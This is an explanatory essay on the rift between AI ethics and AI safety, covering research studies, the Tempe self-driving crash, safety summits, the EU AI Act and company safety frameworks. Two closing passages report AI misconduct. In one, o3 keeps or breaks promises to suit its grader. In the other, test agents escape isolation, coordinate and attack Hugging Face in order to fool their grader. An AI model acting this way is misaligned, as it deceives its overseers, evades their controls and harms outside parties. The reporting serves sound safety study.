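The disagreement became open around 2020. In December 2020 Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, lost her job after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. The paper, which compared language models to parrots, appeared at FAccT in 2021. Many ethics researchers saw her departure as evidence that a company would not tolerate criticism of its most valuable products. Gebru later wrote in Wired that effective altruism was promoting a dangerous kind of AI safety.

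*On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) collects statements from both sides. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, says his heart is mostly with AI safety. He recalls that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the two terms meant much the same thing until he joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety. That November, Aaronson told an audience that the two communities "despise each other".

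Hostility grew in spring 2023, when thousands of people signed a letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments and hundreds of experts signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. *Nature* told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the technology industry, called the extinction argument a "ghost story".

Critics such as Whittaker argued that money, talent and public attention are limited, so legislators who spend time on a hypothetical superintelligence have less time for software that is already helping to jail the wrong people. This harms people who already have the least power. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the result as "deferred justice", because equality has to wait until somebody has dealt with the speculative risk. Some critics added that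 companies deliberately encouraged talk of extinction to divert attention from what they were doing. The argument about resources doesn't depend on this claim, since attention can shift even if everybody is sincere.

Häggström answers that attention need not be a fixed quantity. Alarm about extinction could make people take AI as a whole more seriously, including problems such as bias and surveillance. He cites two early tests. Erich Grunewald found that several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially over the rest of 2023, after that spring's publicity. In an experiment by D. Friedrich, people who had first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for addressing AI ethics problems.

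These tests count against the simple version of the distraction argument, in which every headline about extinction takes one away from ethics research, but they don't settle the matter. ChatGPT had just increased interest in AI, so Grunewald could not tell how much attention ethics would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. Friedrich measured opinions, and people can say they worry about every risk, whereas a foundation or a legislature has to choose among them. An ethics researcher could also point to the large sums that AI safety had received from a few donors, though some of those donors might not have funded fairness research otherwise.

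The two sides also disagree about whether the danger of extinction is real. Häggström complains that ethics researchers who dismiss it as science fiction seldom say which step of the argument fails. This is a fair complaint against anyone who relies on the dismissal alone. But a person could accept that the risk exists and still think that nobody yet knows how to reduce it, and that the next million dollars would do more good in Broward County. The usual reply is that the larger danger must come first, but a problem's size does not show how much a grant will do about it.

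Geoffrey Hinton, the deep learning pioneer, took a position that many people on both sides could accept. He said that digital intelligence replacing humanity was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but that bias and discrimination were happening now and "need to be confronted urgently". Häggström accuses Gebru and Émile Torres of quoting Hinton in 2024 without those last words. In the same article, Gebru and Torres traced AI safety to a family of movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism, that they link to eugenics. They see the same ancestry in accelerationism, the view that companies should build AI as fast as possible. The heads of the leading AI companies give their argument some support, since they signed the statement on extinction and kept racing. But an idea can have a bad ancestry and still be true, so its ancestry is only a reason to check it carefully.

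Häggström expected each side to tell the other to be quiet, but he found that these calls came overwhelmingly from ethics researchers. Safety researchers seldom complained about the actual work of ethics researchers. He takes this as a point in favour of his own side. But the same pattern would also be likely if the distraction argument were partly right, because people who are winning the competition for attention have no need to ask the other side to be quiet.

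Safety researchers and engineers also object that much of the ethics agenda is hard to turn into engineering, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. A programmer can't tell from a call for justice or inclusion what to change in a model's design or training. The objection is stronger against broad critiques of the technology industry, which may give an engineer nothing to act on, than against fairness research. Fairness researchers have produced exact definitions, theorems, and methods for adjusting a program's data, training or outputs. But some remedies are not an engineer's job, as when Congress required hospitals to report accidents after the Therac-25 overdoses.

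The blogger Scott Alexander made a strong case for a truce in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Users had already found ways to make it produce racist insults and instructions for making methamphetamine. Alexander pointed out that AI companies did not know how to control their systems, and that until they did, they could satisfy neither the people who wanted less racist AI nor the people who feared AI would kill them.

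Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, distinguish four ways in which people deal with the conflict:

- **Radical confrontation.** People try to discredit the other side. At best this reveals whose evidence counts and why, but it often turns into personal attacks that drive newcomers away.
- **Disengagement.** People decline to discuss the conflict and say they would rather get on with technical work. Caricatures then go unchallenged, such as the idea that every safety researcher is a longtermist or that ethics is only about fairness formulas.
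- **Compartmentalised coexistence.** People share a conference or committee but divide up the topics. Problems that belong to both fields go unstudied, and researchers in one field reinvent ideas from the other.
- **Critical bridging.** People spell out what they disagree about and work together where their problems overlap, for example by designing a test jointly.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour critical bridging, starting with shared problems before trying to reconcile the two communities or their philosophies. They acknowledge that they may undervalue confrontation where a compromise would only help companies look responsible. Their proposal also doesn't resolve the argument about money, since two groups can agree on a problem and still compete for the same grant.

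### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured the separation by looking at who writes papers together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. Of the 6,442 that remained, they classified 2,874 as pure safety, 2,959 as pure ethics and 609 as mixed, according to which keywords appeared. They labeled authors the same way and studied the 4,564 who had at least two papers.

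One study found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations among AI safety and ethics researchers stayed within one camp. If researchers had chosen partners at random, only about half would have, given the sizes of the two groups, so the preference is strong. Of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent were with other safety researchers, and the corresponding figure for ethics was 68.2 per cent.

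The overall figure of 83.1 per cent probably exaggerates the gap. The three percentages agree exactly if the count covers only collaborations between authors whom Roytburg and Miller placed in one camp or the other. But 51 per cent of the authors in the network had mixed labels, so about half of the people who publish regularly on these subjects have already written something that touches on both. If the count leaves them out, 83.1 per cent describes only the specialists.

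Roytburg and Miller also asked how many people connect the two camps. If Ana and Chloe have never written a paper together but each has written one with Ben, then Ben lies on the shortest path between them. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lay on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller's abstract attributes more than 85 per cent of these links to 5 per cent of papers, but their reported results are for authors. They conclude that the connection between the fields is fragile and depends on a few people.

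Their own check weakens this conclusion. When they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the same authors, the top 5 per cent still lay on 86.4 per cent of the paths. Most of the concentration therefore comes from how scientists generally collaborate, with a few prolific people writing papers with many others. The number of steps between researchers is better evidence of separation. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of the possible safety-ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5 per cent after shuffling.

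The sample leaves out journals, preprints and company reports, where much safety research appears. It also leaves out authors with a single paper, who were 78 per cent of the total. Co-authorship measures who works together, so a safety researcher who regularly reads FAccT papers but never writes one with an ethicist counts as isolated.

### What they work on

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the papers' subjects rather than their authors. For ethics, they took all 1,770 papers published since 2018 at FAccT and a sister conference on AI, ethics and society. For safety, which had no such conference, they took 383 papers from an earlier review and added 1,397 from 35 organisations and some individual researchers. They stopped collecting in July 2025.

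To follow the trend, they used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content have similar lists. The two sets of papers became more alike over time, mostly because safety papers grew closer to the average ethics paper. Ethics papers did not move towards safety in the same way. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers' growing use of AI to write their abstracts may explain some of the recent convergence, because it makes writing styles more uniform.

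One of them then read the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three risks and remedies. Seven kinds of risk turned up often in both fields:

- models whose workings nobody can explain
- systems that do not match what people need from them
- misleading benchmarks
- weak governance
- secrecy about training data
- data that change after training
- deliberate misuse

AI safety and AI ethics often study the same problem for different reasons. When data change after training, safety researchers mostly ask whether the program still works, while ethics researchers ask whether it is still fair. Safety researchers want explanations to prevent failures, and ethics researchers want them so that people can hold someone responsible afterwards. Both fields also want to learn what people value, which safety researchers have often tried to do by inferring a reward from human behaviour or choices.

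Few other subjects spread from one field to the other. Ethics researchers often involve the people affected by a system in its design, but safety researchers almost never do. Only ethics researchers paid much attention to software that manages workers, or to how people can appeal automated decisions. Only safety researchers worked on self-improving AI systems, collusion between agents, and monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions.

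The way the samples were chosen affects how much overlap they contain. A paper counts as ethics because of where it appeared, so a study of attacks on chatbots counts as ethics if FAccT published it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out blog posts, although safety researchers publish many of their arguments about extinction on LessWrong and its offshoot. The remaining safety papers are mostly about robustness, testing and the inner workings of models, the parts of the field closest to ordinary computer science.

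## What does the field's technical work leave out of society?

The 2016 dispute over the COMPAS scores showed fairness researchers that no formula could tell a court which errors matter most. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, a group of computer scientists and social scientists argued that the problem went deeper than the choice of formula (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019). Programmers learn to describe a component by its inputs and outputs and to ignore everything around it, a habit computer scientists call abstraction. The group argued that fairness belongs to a court or an employer as a whole, so programmers will not find it by looking inside the software.

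"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" (2019) named five mistakes, the "abstraction traps", that follow from designing technical systems without accounting for their social context. Andrus and colleagues then used the traps to compare AI safety with neighbouring fields. Most of the 2019 paper's argument about fairness also applies to safety.

### The five traps

Researchers fall into the framing trap when they leave out part of the system that has to be fair or safe. Selbst and colleagues discuss software that advises judges on whether to release defendants before trial. Suppose its makers guarantee that it recommends jail at the same rate for two groups, 30 people in every 100. If the judge overrules it for 10 of the 30 in one group and 2 of the 30 in the other, the court jails 20 people from the first group and 28 from the second, even though the software's recommendations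 met the guarantee. AI safety researchers run the same risk when they propose a monitor that flags an AI agent's suspicious actions for a person to review. The proposal works only if the person reads the flags, and Therac-25 operators saw so many warnings that they learned to ignore them. Andrus and colleagues give AI safety some credit for widening the usual frame, which takes the objective as given, because some of its researchers ask whether the objective matches what people want.

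The portability trap arises because programmers value code that works anywhere. Selbst and colleagues cite the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa because their engineers had not considered how villages would share a generator or pay for electricity. Companies that sell general-purpose AI risk the same trap because they offer one model for every setting. A model that refuses to give medical advice may be safe as a homework helper but dangerous on a clinic's night line. Part of this problem is what Amodei and colleagues call distributional shift, in which a model meets data unlike its training data. But a new setting also changes who is responsible and what counts as a mistake, and Selbst and colleagues point out that statistical methods for adapting a model to new data do not represent such changes.

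The formalism trap is the assumption that a formula can fully capture a social idea. An employer who fires someone because of her race breaks the law, while one who fires the same person for another reason may not, although the outcome is identical. A definition of fairness based only on outcomes cannot distinguish the two cases, and definitions of alignment based only on outcomes have the same gap. A machine might predict perfectly which treatment a patient would choose and give it to her without asking, and she would still have a complaint. People also disagree about what fairness and safety mean, and change their minds, whereas a program needs a fixed definition. Andrus and colleagues conclude that a system is less valid if the public cannot influence it.

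New technology also changes the people who use it, and designers who overlook this fall into the ripple effect trap. When two similar hospitals introduced CT scanners, radiologists and technicians used the machines in an existing struggle over who could interpret the results. Judges have at least seven reasons to punish, including rehabilitation and deterrence, but a risk score measures only how dangerous a person is and may lead them to neglect the other reasons. AI safety research has had a large ripple effect too. Christiano and colleagues meant training from human choices as a step towards alignment, but it helped to make ChatGPT, which sped up the race that many safety researchers feared. Testing only whether the technique made models follow instructions would not have revealed this effect.

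The last trap, solutionism, is overlooking the possibility that the best solution involves no new technology. Some people in AI safety avoid this trap and campaign to halt AI development, but most technical researchers assume that somebody will build the system and ask how to make it safer. Their usual reason is Vinge's argument that if one country holds back, another will go ahead. This is a political claim, and researchers who rely on it without examining it leave the most important question out of their analysis.

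The traps are more useful as questions than as a standard, because Selbst and colleagues admit that nobody can design for every social circumstance. They suggest including at least one technical element and one social element, such as an institution or a possible human action. This test is too easy, since the off-switch game passes it by including a single user. Andrus and colleagues advise asking about the traps in reverse order, starting with whether the technical solution is worth designing.

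### A death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, was driving itself, with one employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

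| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
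| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The system detected her in good time but never identified her as a person crossing the road. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new, stationary object. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had limited how hard it could brake (7 metres per second squared) and how quickly braking could increase (by 5 metres per second squared each second). Full braking would therefore have taken 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach, longer than the time left. Uber had also programmed the system to wait one second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. After that second, a crash was unavoidable, and the system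 sounded an alert and began to slow gently, because its designers did not want it to brake hard only to soften a collision. The operator grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, at 39 miles per hour.

The crash fits Amodei and colleagues' 2016 list of technical problems fairly well. The car met a situation its designers had not prepared it for, which is close to distributional shift, and it did not become more cautious when its classifications kept changing. The crash was also a case of unsafe exploration. Unlike the robot with the wet mop, the program was not learning by trial and error, but the company was exploring by testing unfinished software where a mistake could kill somebody.

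An engineer who reads the crash this way repairs the software, as Uber did. The revised system kept an object's history when the classification changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and no longer waited before braking. When Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, the system recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided her. But Uber's engineers knew which accident they had to prevent, so the simulation cannot show how the software would handle behaviour that nobody had thought of.

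An investigator in Leveson's tradition would treat the crash as a failure of control and ask why nothing stopped a known weakness in unfinished software from harming a pedestrian. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber switched it off whenever the experimental system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Uber and Volvo solved both problems after the crash, so they could probably have solved them before it.

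That left the operator. A camera inside the car showed that she looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She had already completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and people are bad at watching a machine that seldom fails, as Bainbridge had explained in 1983. In the autumn of 2017 Uber had gone from two people in each car to one, partly so that it could run more cars. Supervisors seldom checked the camera recordings, although within eleven months they had caught 18 operators breaking the rule on phones.

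Uber also failed to use what it knew. It trained its operators with motorised dummies that stepped into the road away from crosswalks, and operators said they routinely met such pedestrians, but the software made no allowance for them. No one at the division worked full-time on safety, and the head of operations, who covered it, had no experience in safety management. The government exercised little control over the company. Arizona did not require an application from anyone testing a self-driving car with a person inside, and federal regulators invited companies to submit safety reports but neither required nor evaluated them.

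The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. Its formal finding therefore only partly treated the crash as a failure of the whole system. The criminal case likewise centered on the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely control.

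The two readings lead to different repairs, and the evidence for those repairs varies a great deal:

| Change | Evidence that it would have helped |
|---|---|
| Better software | Uber's simulation avoided the crash |
| Volvo's own braking left on | Volvo's simulation avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations, and hit the pedestrian at under 10 miles per hour in the other three |
| An attentive operator | The NTSB calculated that she would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react, probably enough to avoid or soften the crash |
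| A second operator, or live monitoring of the first | Research on people who watch automated systems, but no test of this case |
| A state permit that required a safety plan | None; nobody had measured whether such rules work |

Volvo's own simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got a similar result with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The most important difference between the first two repairs is that Volvo's braking did not depend on anyone knowing what was wrong with Uber's software, so it would have given some protection against faults Uber's engineers had not yet found. This is the main argument for independent safeguards.

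Evidence is lacking for the entries further down the table. California has stricter rules than Arizona and requires companies testing self-driving cars to report how often the automated system hands control back to the operator or the operator takes over. Critics told regulators that this could make testing more dangerous, since a company can improve its figures by keeping the system in control for longer. If the critics are right, the regulators themselves fell into the ripple effect trap.

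### What the critics propose

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who studies how to audit AI, and Roel Dobbe compared Amodei and colleagues' list with real accidents. They concluded that safety researchers concentrate on what a developer controls, such as the reward and the conditions of training. According to Raji and Dobbe, investigators hardly ever attribute such accidents to a technical malfunction and usually find a chain of bad interactions between the system, its users and other people. The Tempe crash only partly fits this account, because investigators found many bad interactions but also a program that could not recognise a woman with a bicycle.

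Dobbe had already written a more philosophical paper with Thomas Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz, "Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence", published in 2021. They argue that mathematics cannot remove the vagueness of the word "safe", because people disagree about what it should cover, so developers need channels through which the people affected can object at each stage of a system's design. They make deliberation a goal of AI safety as well as a means to it. Uber's one-second delay is a good example of a hard choice. A car that brakes for every false alarm is unpleasant to ride in and may be hit from behind, while a car that waits will sometimes hit somebody. Uber's engineers made this choice by themselves, and the people who walked along that road did not know about it.

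The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson brought the argument to a wider scientific audience in July 2023 with a *Science* editorial, "AI safety on whose terms?" They argued that no group of experts, and certainly not technologists alone, should decide which risks count and whose values a safe system should follow, and that people should ask whether a system should exist before asking how to align it. A workshop at Stanford University took up the approach under the name "sociotechnical AI safety", which has since become a common label for work that tries to combine the two traditions.

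Dobbe returned to the subject in February 2025, days after 96 experts published the first full International AI Safety Report. He mainly objected to its definitions. The report's glossary defined a system as AI models plus components such as user interfaces and content filters, and left out people. It defined safety as the property of avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe argued that this describes a model's reliability, which is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A face-recognition program can work perfectly while a government uses it to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but flying remains safe because crews get new measurements and train for sudden changes.

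Dobbe also applied Leveson's "curse of flexibility" to general-purpose AI. Programmers face almost none of the physical limits that steel places on a bridge builder, so software grows until nobody understands what it should do. Dobbe thought large language models were the extreme case, and that filters and extra training added afterwards only patch them. He concluded that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, and that many safety-critical workplaces would do better with simpler systems.

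This conclusion is too strong. Engineers can compare two sets of brakes even though they can't certify either as safe without knowing the vehicle. Similarly, nobody can certify a model as safe for every use, but a model that seldom explains how to make a weapon is better to build on than one that often does. It is easier to defend Dobbe's narrower advice to first decide what must never happen in a particular hospital or factory, and then work out what each part, including the model, has to do to prevent it.

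Kroll and colleagues offer the most practical remedies for organisations. They want senior staff whose job is safety, a culture that rewards people who habitually look for faults, honest reviews after violations and near misses, and records that let investigators trace decisions. They say these measures can improve safety but never solve it. After the crash, Uber adopted several such measures, including a separate safety department and a rule that any employee could ask for testing to stop.

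### Testing people as well as models

In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed evaluating AI in three layers: what a model can do by itself, what happens when people use it, and how its widespread use affects institutions and society. They found that most existing tests covered only the first layer.

A 2025 trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford shows how much the first two layers can differ. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. Some participants used one of three language models, and a control group relied on whatever they would normally use.

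| | Models by themselves | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a language model did no better than the control group. They often left out details the model needed or did not act on a correct suggestion. Tests with simulated patients, played by a language model, did not predict how real people would do. A company that tested only the model's medical knowledge would have greatly overestimated how much it helped.

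The participants were not actually ill, and the models date from 2024. A newer model that asks better questions might close much of the gap. That fix would be technical, but developers would know they needed it only because someone had tested earlier models on people.

Researchers have also begun to learn from past harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents in which AI was involved in harm to children. The causes often combine. For example, a child may get past a weak age check, stay because a recommendation system is designed to hold attention, and talk to a chatbot designed to be persuasive, on a service with no way to pass a child in crisis to an adult who can help. A test of the chatbot alone might catch the persuasion but would miss the lack of a way to reach an adult. Collections of incidents have the opposite weakness from trials, since they include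 only harm that somebody noticed and reported, and cannot show how often the same combination did no harm.

The third layer remains the hardest to measure because researchers can't randomly assign countries to adopt AI in their courts, the way Bean and colleagues randomly assigned people to use a model or not. They have to compare places that chose different rules for their own reasons. The NTSB faced the same difficulty when it tried to compare California with Arizona.

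### What technical researchers can reply

Some failures do lie in the model. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, o3 kept or broke its promise largely to suit its grader, and no careless operator or absent regulator was to blame. Such models also pose a particular problem for system safety, because Leveson's method depends on feedback. Investigators can repair a broken sensor, but a model that behaves well mainly when it expects a grader to reward good behaviour can make the feedback misleading even when every instrument works. Better staffing alone does not solve that problem, and perhaps only researchers who study the inside of models can.

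A critic can rightly answer that people chose the grader, the training and the release date, which explains who is responsible but not how to build a better grader.

Technical researchers also point out that others can test their methods. If someone claims that a new training method reduces cheating, a rival can repeat the training and count how often the model cheats. Nobody can rerun the Tempe crash with a better safety culture in place. But this reply answers only part of the critics' case, because Volvo's simulation and the Oxford trial both tested something wider than a model. Such tests are slower and more expensive. A laboratory can repeat a training run many times in the weeks it takes to recruit a thousand volunteers, so the field will tend to know more about models than about people even if its members value both equally.

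The most damaging reply is that broad social analysis often gives an engineer nothing to do. An engineer told to "include the affected communities" still doesn't know which communities to include, at what stage, or what to do when they disagree with one another. "Hard Choices" is open to this objection because a group that treats deliberation as a goal still needs a way to decide when it has deliberated enough, and a company can hold meetings indefinitely while it keeps selling the product.

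Accident investigators have shown that the fault can be avoided. The NTSB's report on the Tempe crash made six recommendations to four named bodies. It asked Arizona, for example, to require every company that tests self-driving cars to submit a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and to have experts review the plan before granting a permit. Officials can carry out a recommendation this specific, and journalists can check whether they have.

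## What happened when safety became the business of governments and companies?

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories. Horvitz's panel had doubted such fears in 2009, but now the heads of the companies building the most capable models publicly endorsed them.

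The statement proposed no remedy, which made it easy to sign. An executive who wanted a new regulator and one who wanted none could both agree with it. Its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short text might open up the discussion.

Governments responded within six months. On 1 and 2 November 2023 Britain held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked on German codes during the war. The UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the United States and China, had agreed on a declaration with the European Union. Most of the field's writing over the previous twenty years had concerned what a machine might do, but *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) assigned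 duties to people. The declaration, which was not binding, said that developers of the most powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. It encouraged them to be open about how they would measure dangerous abilities and prevent "misuse and issues of control". It also mentioned human rights, inclusive growth and public trust, which were concerns of AI ethics researchers.

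On the second day a smaller group discussed testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that recognised the importance of working together on it. The list does not include China. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, and the United States announced one the same week, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement standards agency. Until then, usually only a model's developer could test it thoroughly before release. The institutes gave governments staff who could also do this, but they needed the company's permission and could not stop a release.

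### Later summits and new names

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, to say in advance what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to build or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. A group of governments also agreed to link their safety institutes in a network. France hosted the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, named it the AI Action Summit, and gave more attention to investment and jobs. The United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, said that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI. India's AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, gave priority to development and to poorer countries' access to the technology. The summits had dropped "safety" from their names after the first meeting, in Britain,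 and diplomats increasingly treated it as one subject among several.

Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The minister responsible, Kyle (2025), told a parliamentary committee in a letter that the new name better reflected the institute's work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government (2025) called the change a "reset". In 2023 the institute's remit had ranged from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reported that the renamed institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Loss of control remained in its remit. In a written statement to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that danger might come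 "from the models themselves", and concluded that Britain must not ignore it.

The American change sounded sharper. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated 3 June, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes Lutnick's complaint that officials had used national security as a guise for "censorship and regulations". According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and defend American interests against burdensome foreign rules. NIST (2025) described it as industry's main government contact for testing.

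Much of the work continued. The old institute had set up a taskforce in which experts from the defence, energy, health and intelligence agencies tested models for threats to national security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* records that the taskforce was still expanding under CAISI in May 2026. Both governments kept working on the dangers that their defence and police departments already understood. No comparable department protected work on bias, which ethics researchers had feared would be neglected.

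### The European Union's product law

The European Union instead passed a law, the AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024. Its structure comes from EU rules for products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Under those rules, legislators state what a safe product must achieve and leave the technical details to standards bodies. A lift maker lists the ways the lift could drop, trap or crush people, designs it to prevent them, usually by following a European standard, and keeps the evidence on file. For more dangerous products, an approved outside body also checks the design or the factory. The maker then attaches the CE mark, which allows it to sell the lift anywhere in the EU. National inspectors can order a dangerous product off the market.

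The Act applies this procedure to "high-risk" AI, which falls into two groups. The first is AI that acts as a safety component in products already covered by such laws, such as software that controls a lift's doors. The second is AI for a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, school admissions, credit scoring and policing. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must state the software's purpose, analyse its risks, examine the training data for bias, make it keep logs, and design it so that a person can oversee and overrule it. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the company checks its own compliance.

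The method fits some of these duties better than others. Engineers can agree how much weight a cable must bear. But a standards committee that tries to specify fair hiring software runs into the conflict between measures of fairness that Chouldechova proved for the COMPAS scores, and has to choose between them on behalf of people it has never consulted.

Product law also assumes that a product has a specific purpose, but the same language model can draft poems and screen job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added a separate set of duties for general-purpose models. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 calculations have to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents, unless they can show that their model does not pose such risks. The threshold is easy to check, but it is only a rough guide to danger, since developers keep finding ways to build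 more capable models with the same amount of computing.

These duties began in August 2025. The high-risk duties were due to start a year later, but the European Commission argued that the technical standards were not ready, and product law of this kind works poorly without them. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review. It also banned "nudification" apps, which produce fake naked pictures of real people, from 2 December 2026. At the end of 2026, the Act's main duties applied to the makers of the largest models but not yet to the makers of hiring software, though older laws on discrimination and data protection already applied to them.

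### How a company's safety framework works

Companies had meanwhile been writing rules for themselves. Anthropic published the first detailed framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. According to the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies set up, a developer using this method names in advance the abilities that would create an intolerable risk without safeguards, and decides how to test for them.

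One such ability is helping people with basic technical training to make and use a biological weapon. To test for it, a developer can ask novices to simulate the core steps, some with the model's help and some without. Suppose 10 out of 100 succeed without the model and 30 out of 100 succeed with it. The developer must then judge whether tripling the success rate crosses the threshold. If it does, the framework requires certain safeguards before release, such as filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who may use an unfiltered version, and protection against theft of the model.

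The method is meant to make a company set the threshold before it has a finished model, a launch date and impatient customers. But the same company also runs the test, interprets the result and can rewrite the framework. OpenAI's first version covered cyberattacks, persuasion, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The second, in April 2025, removed persuasion from the categories that could block a release. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that the head of the team responsible for the framework had left the post weeks earlier without a public announcement, and that OpenAI had also replaced his predecessor quietly.

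A dispute in February 2026 showed how much safety rules depend on interpretation. OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, that it classified as high-risk for cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing the model without the special safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this model could not do. OpenAI was therefore both interpreting its own rule and judging whether it had followed it.

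California had just made this kind of dispute a legal matter. A state law, SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow frameworks for preventing catastrophic risks, which it defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also forbids misleading statements about compliance. This gives outsiders commitments to enforce, but a company that promises little has less to comply with, so the law may reward vague frameworks unless regulators or competitors insist on precise ones.

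### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models, including an unreleased one. It launched tens of thousands of agents (programs that use a model to carry out long tasks) and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models.

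These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both non-profits. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the right answers, but believed that an automated grader would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained improperly. The attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the grader worked so that the agents could fool it, not to steal answers, as most people had assumed. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built the check the agents feared, so the agents' first method would have succeeded.

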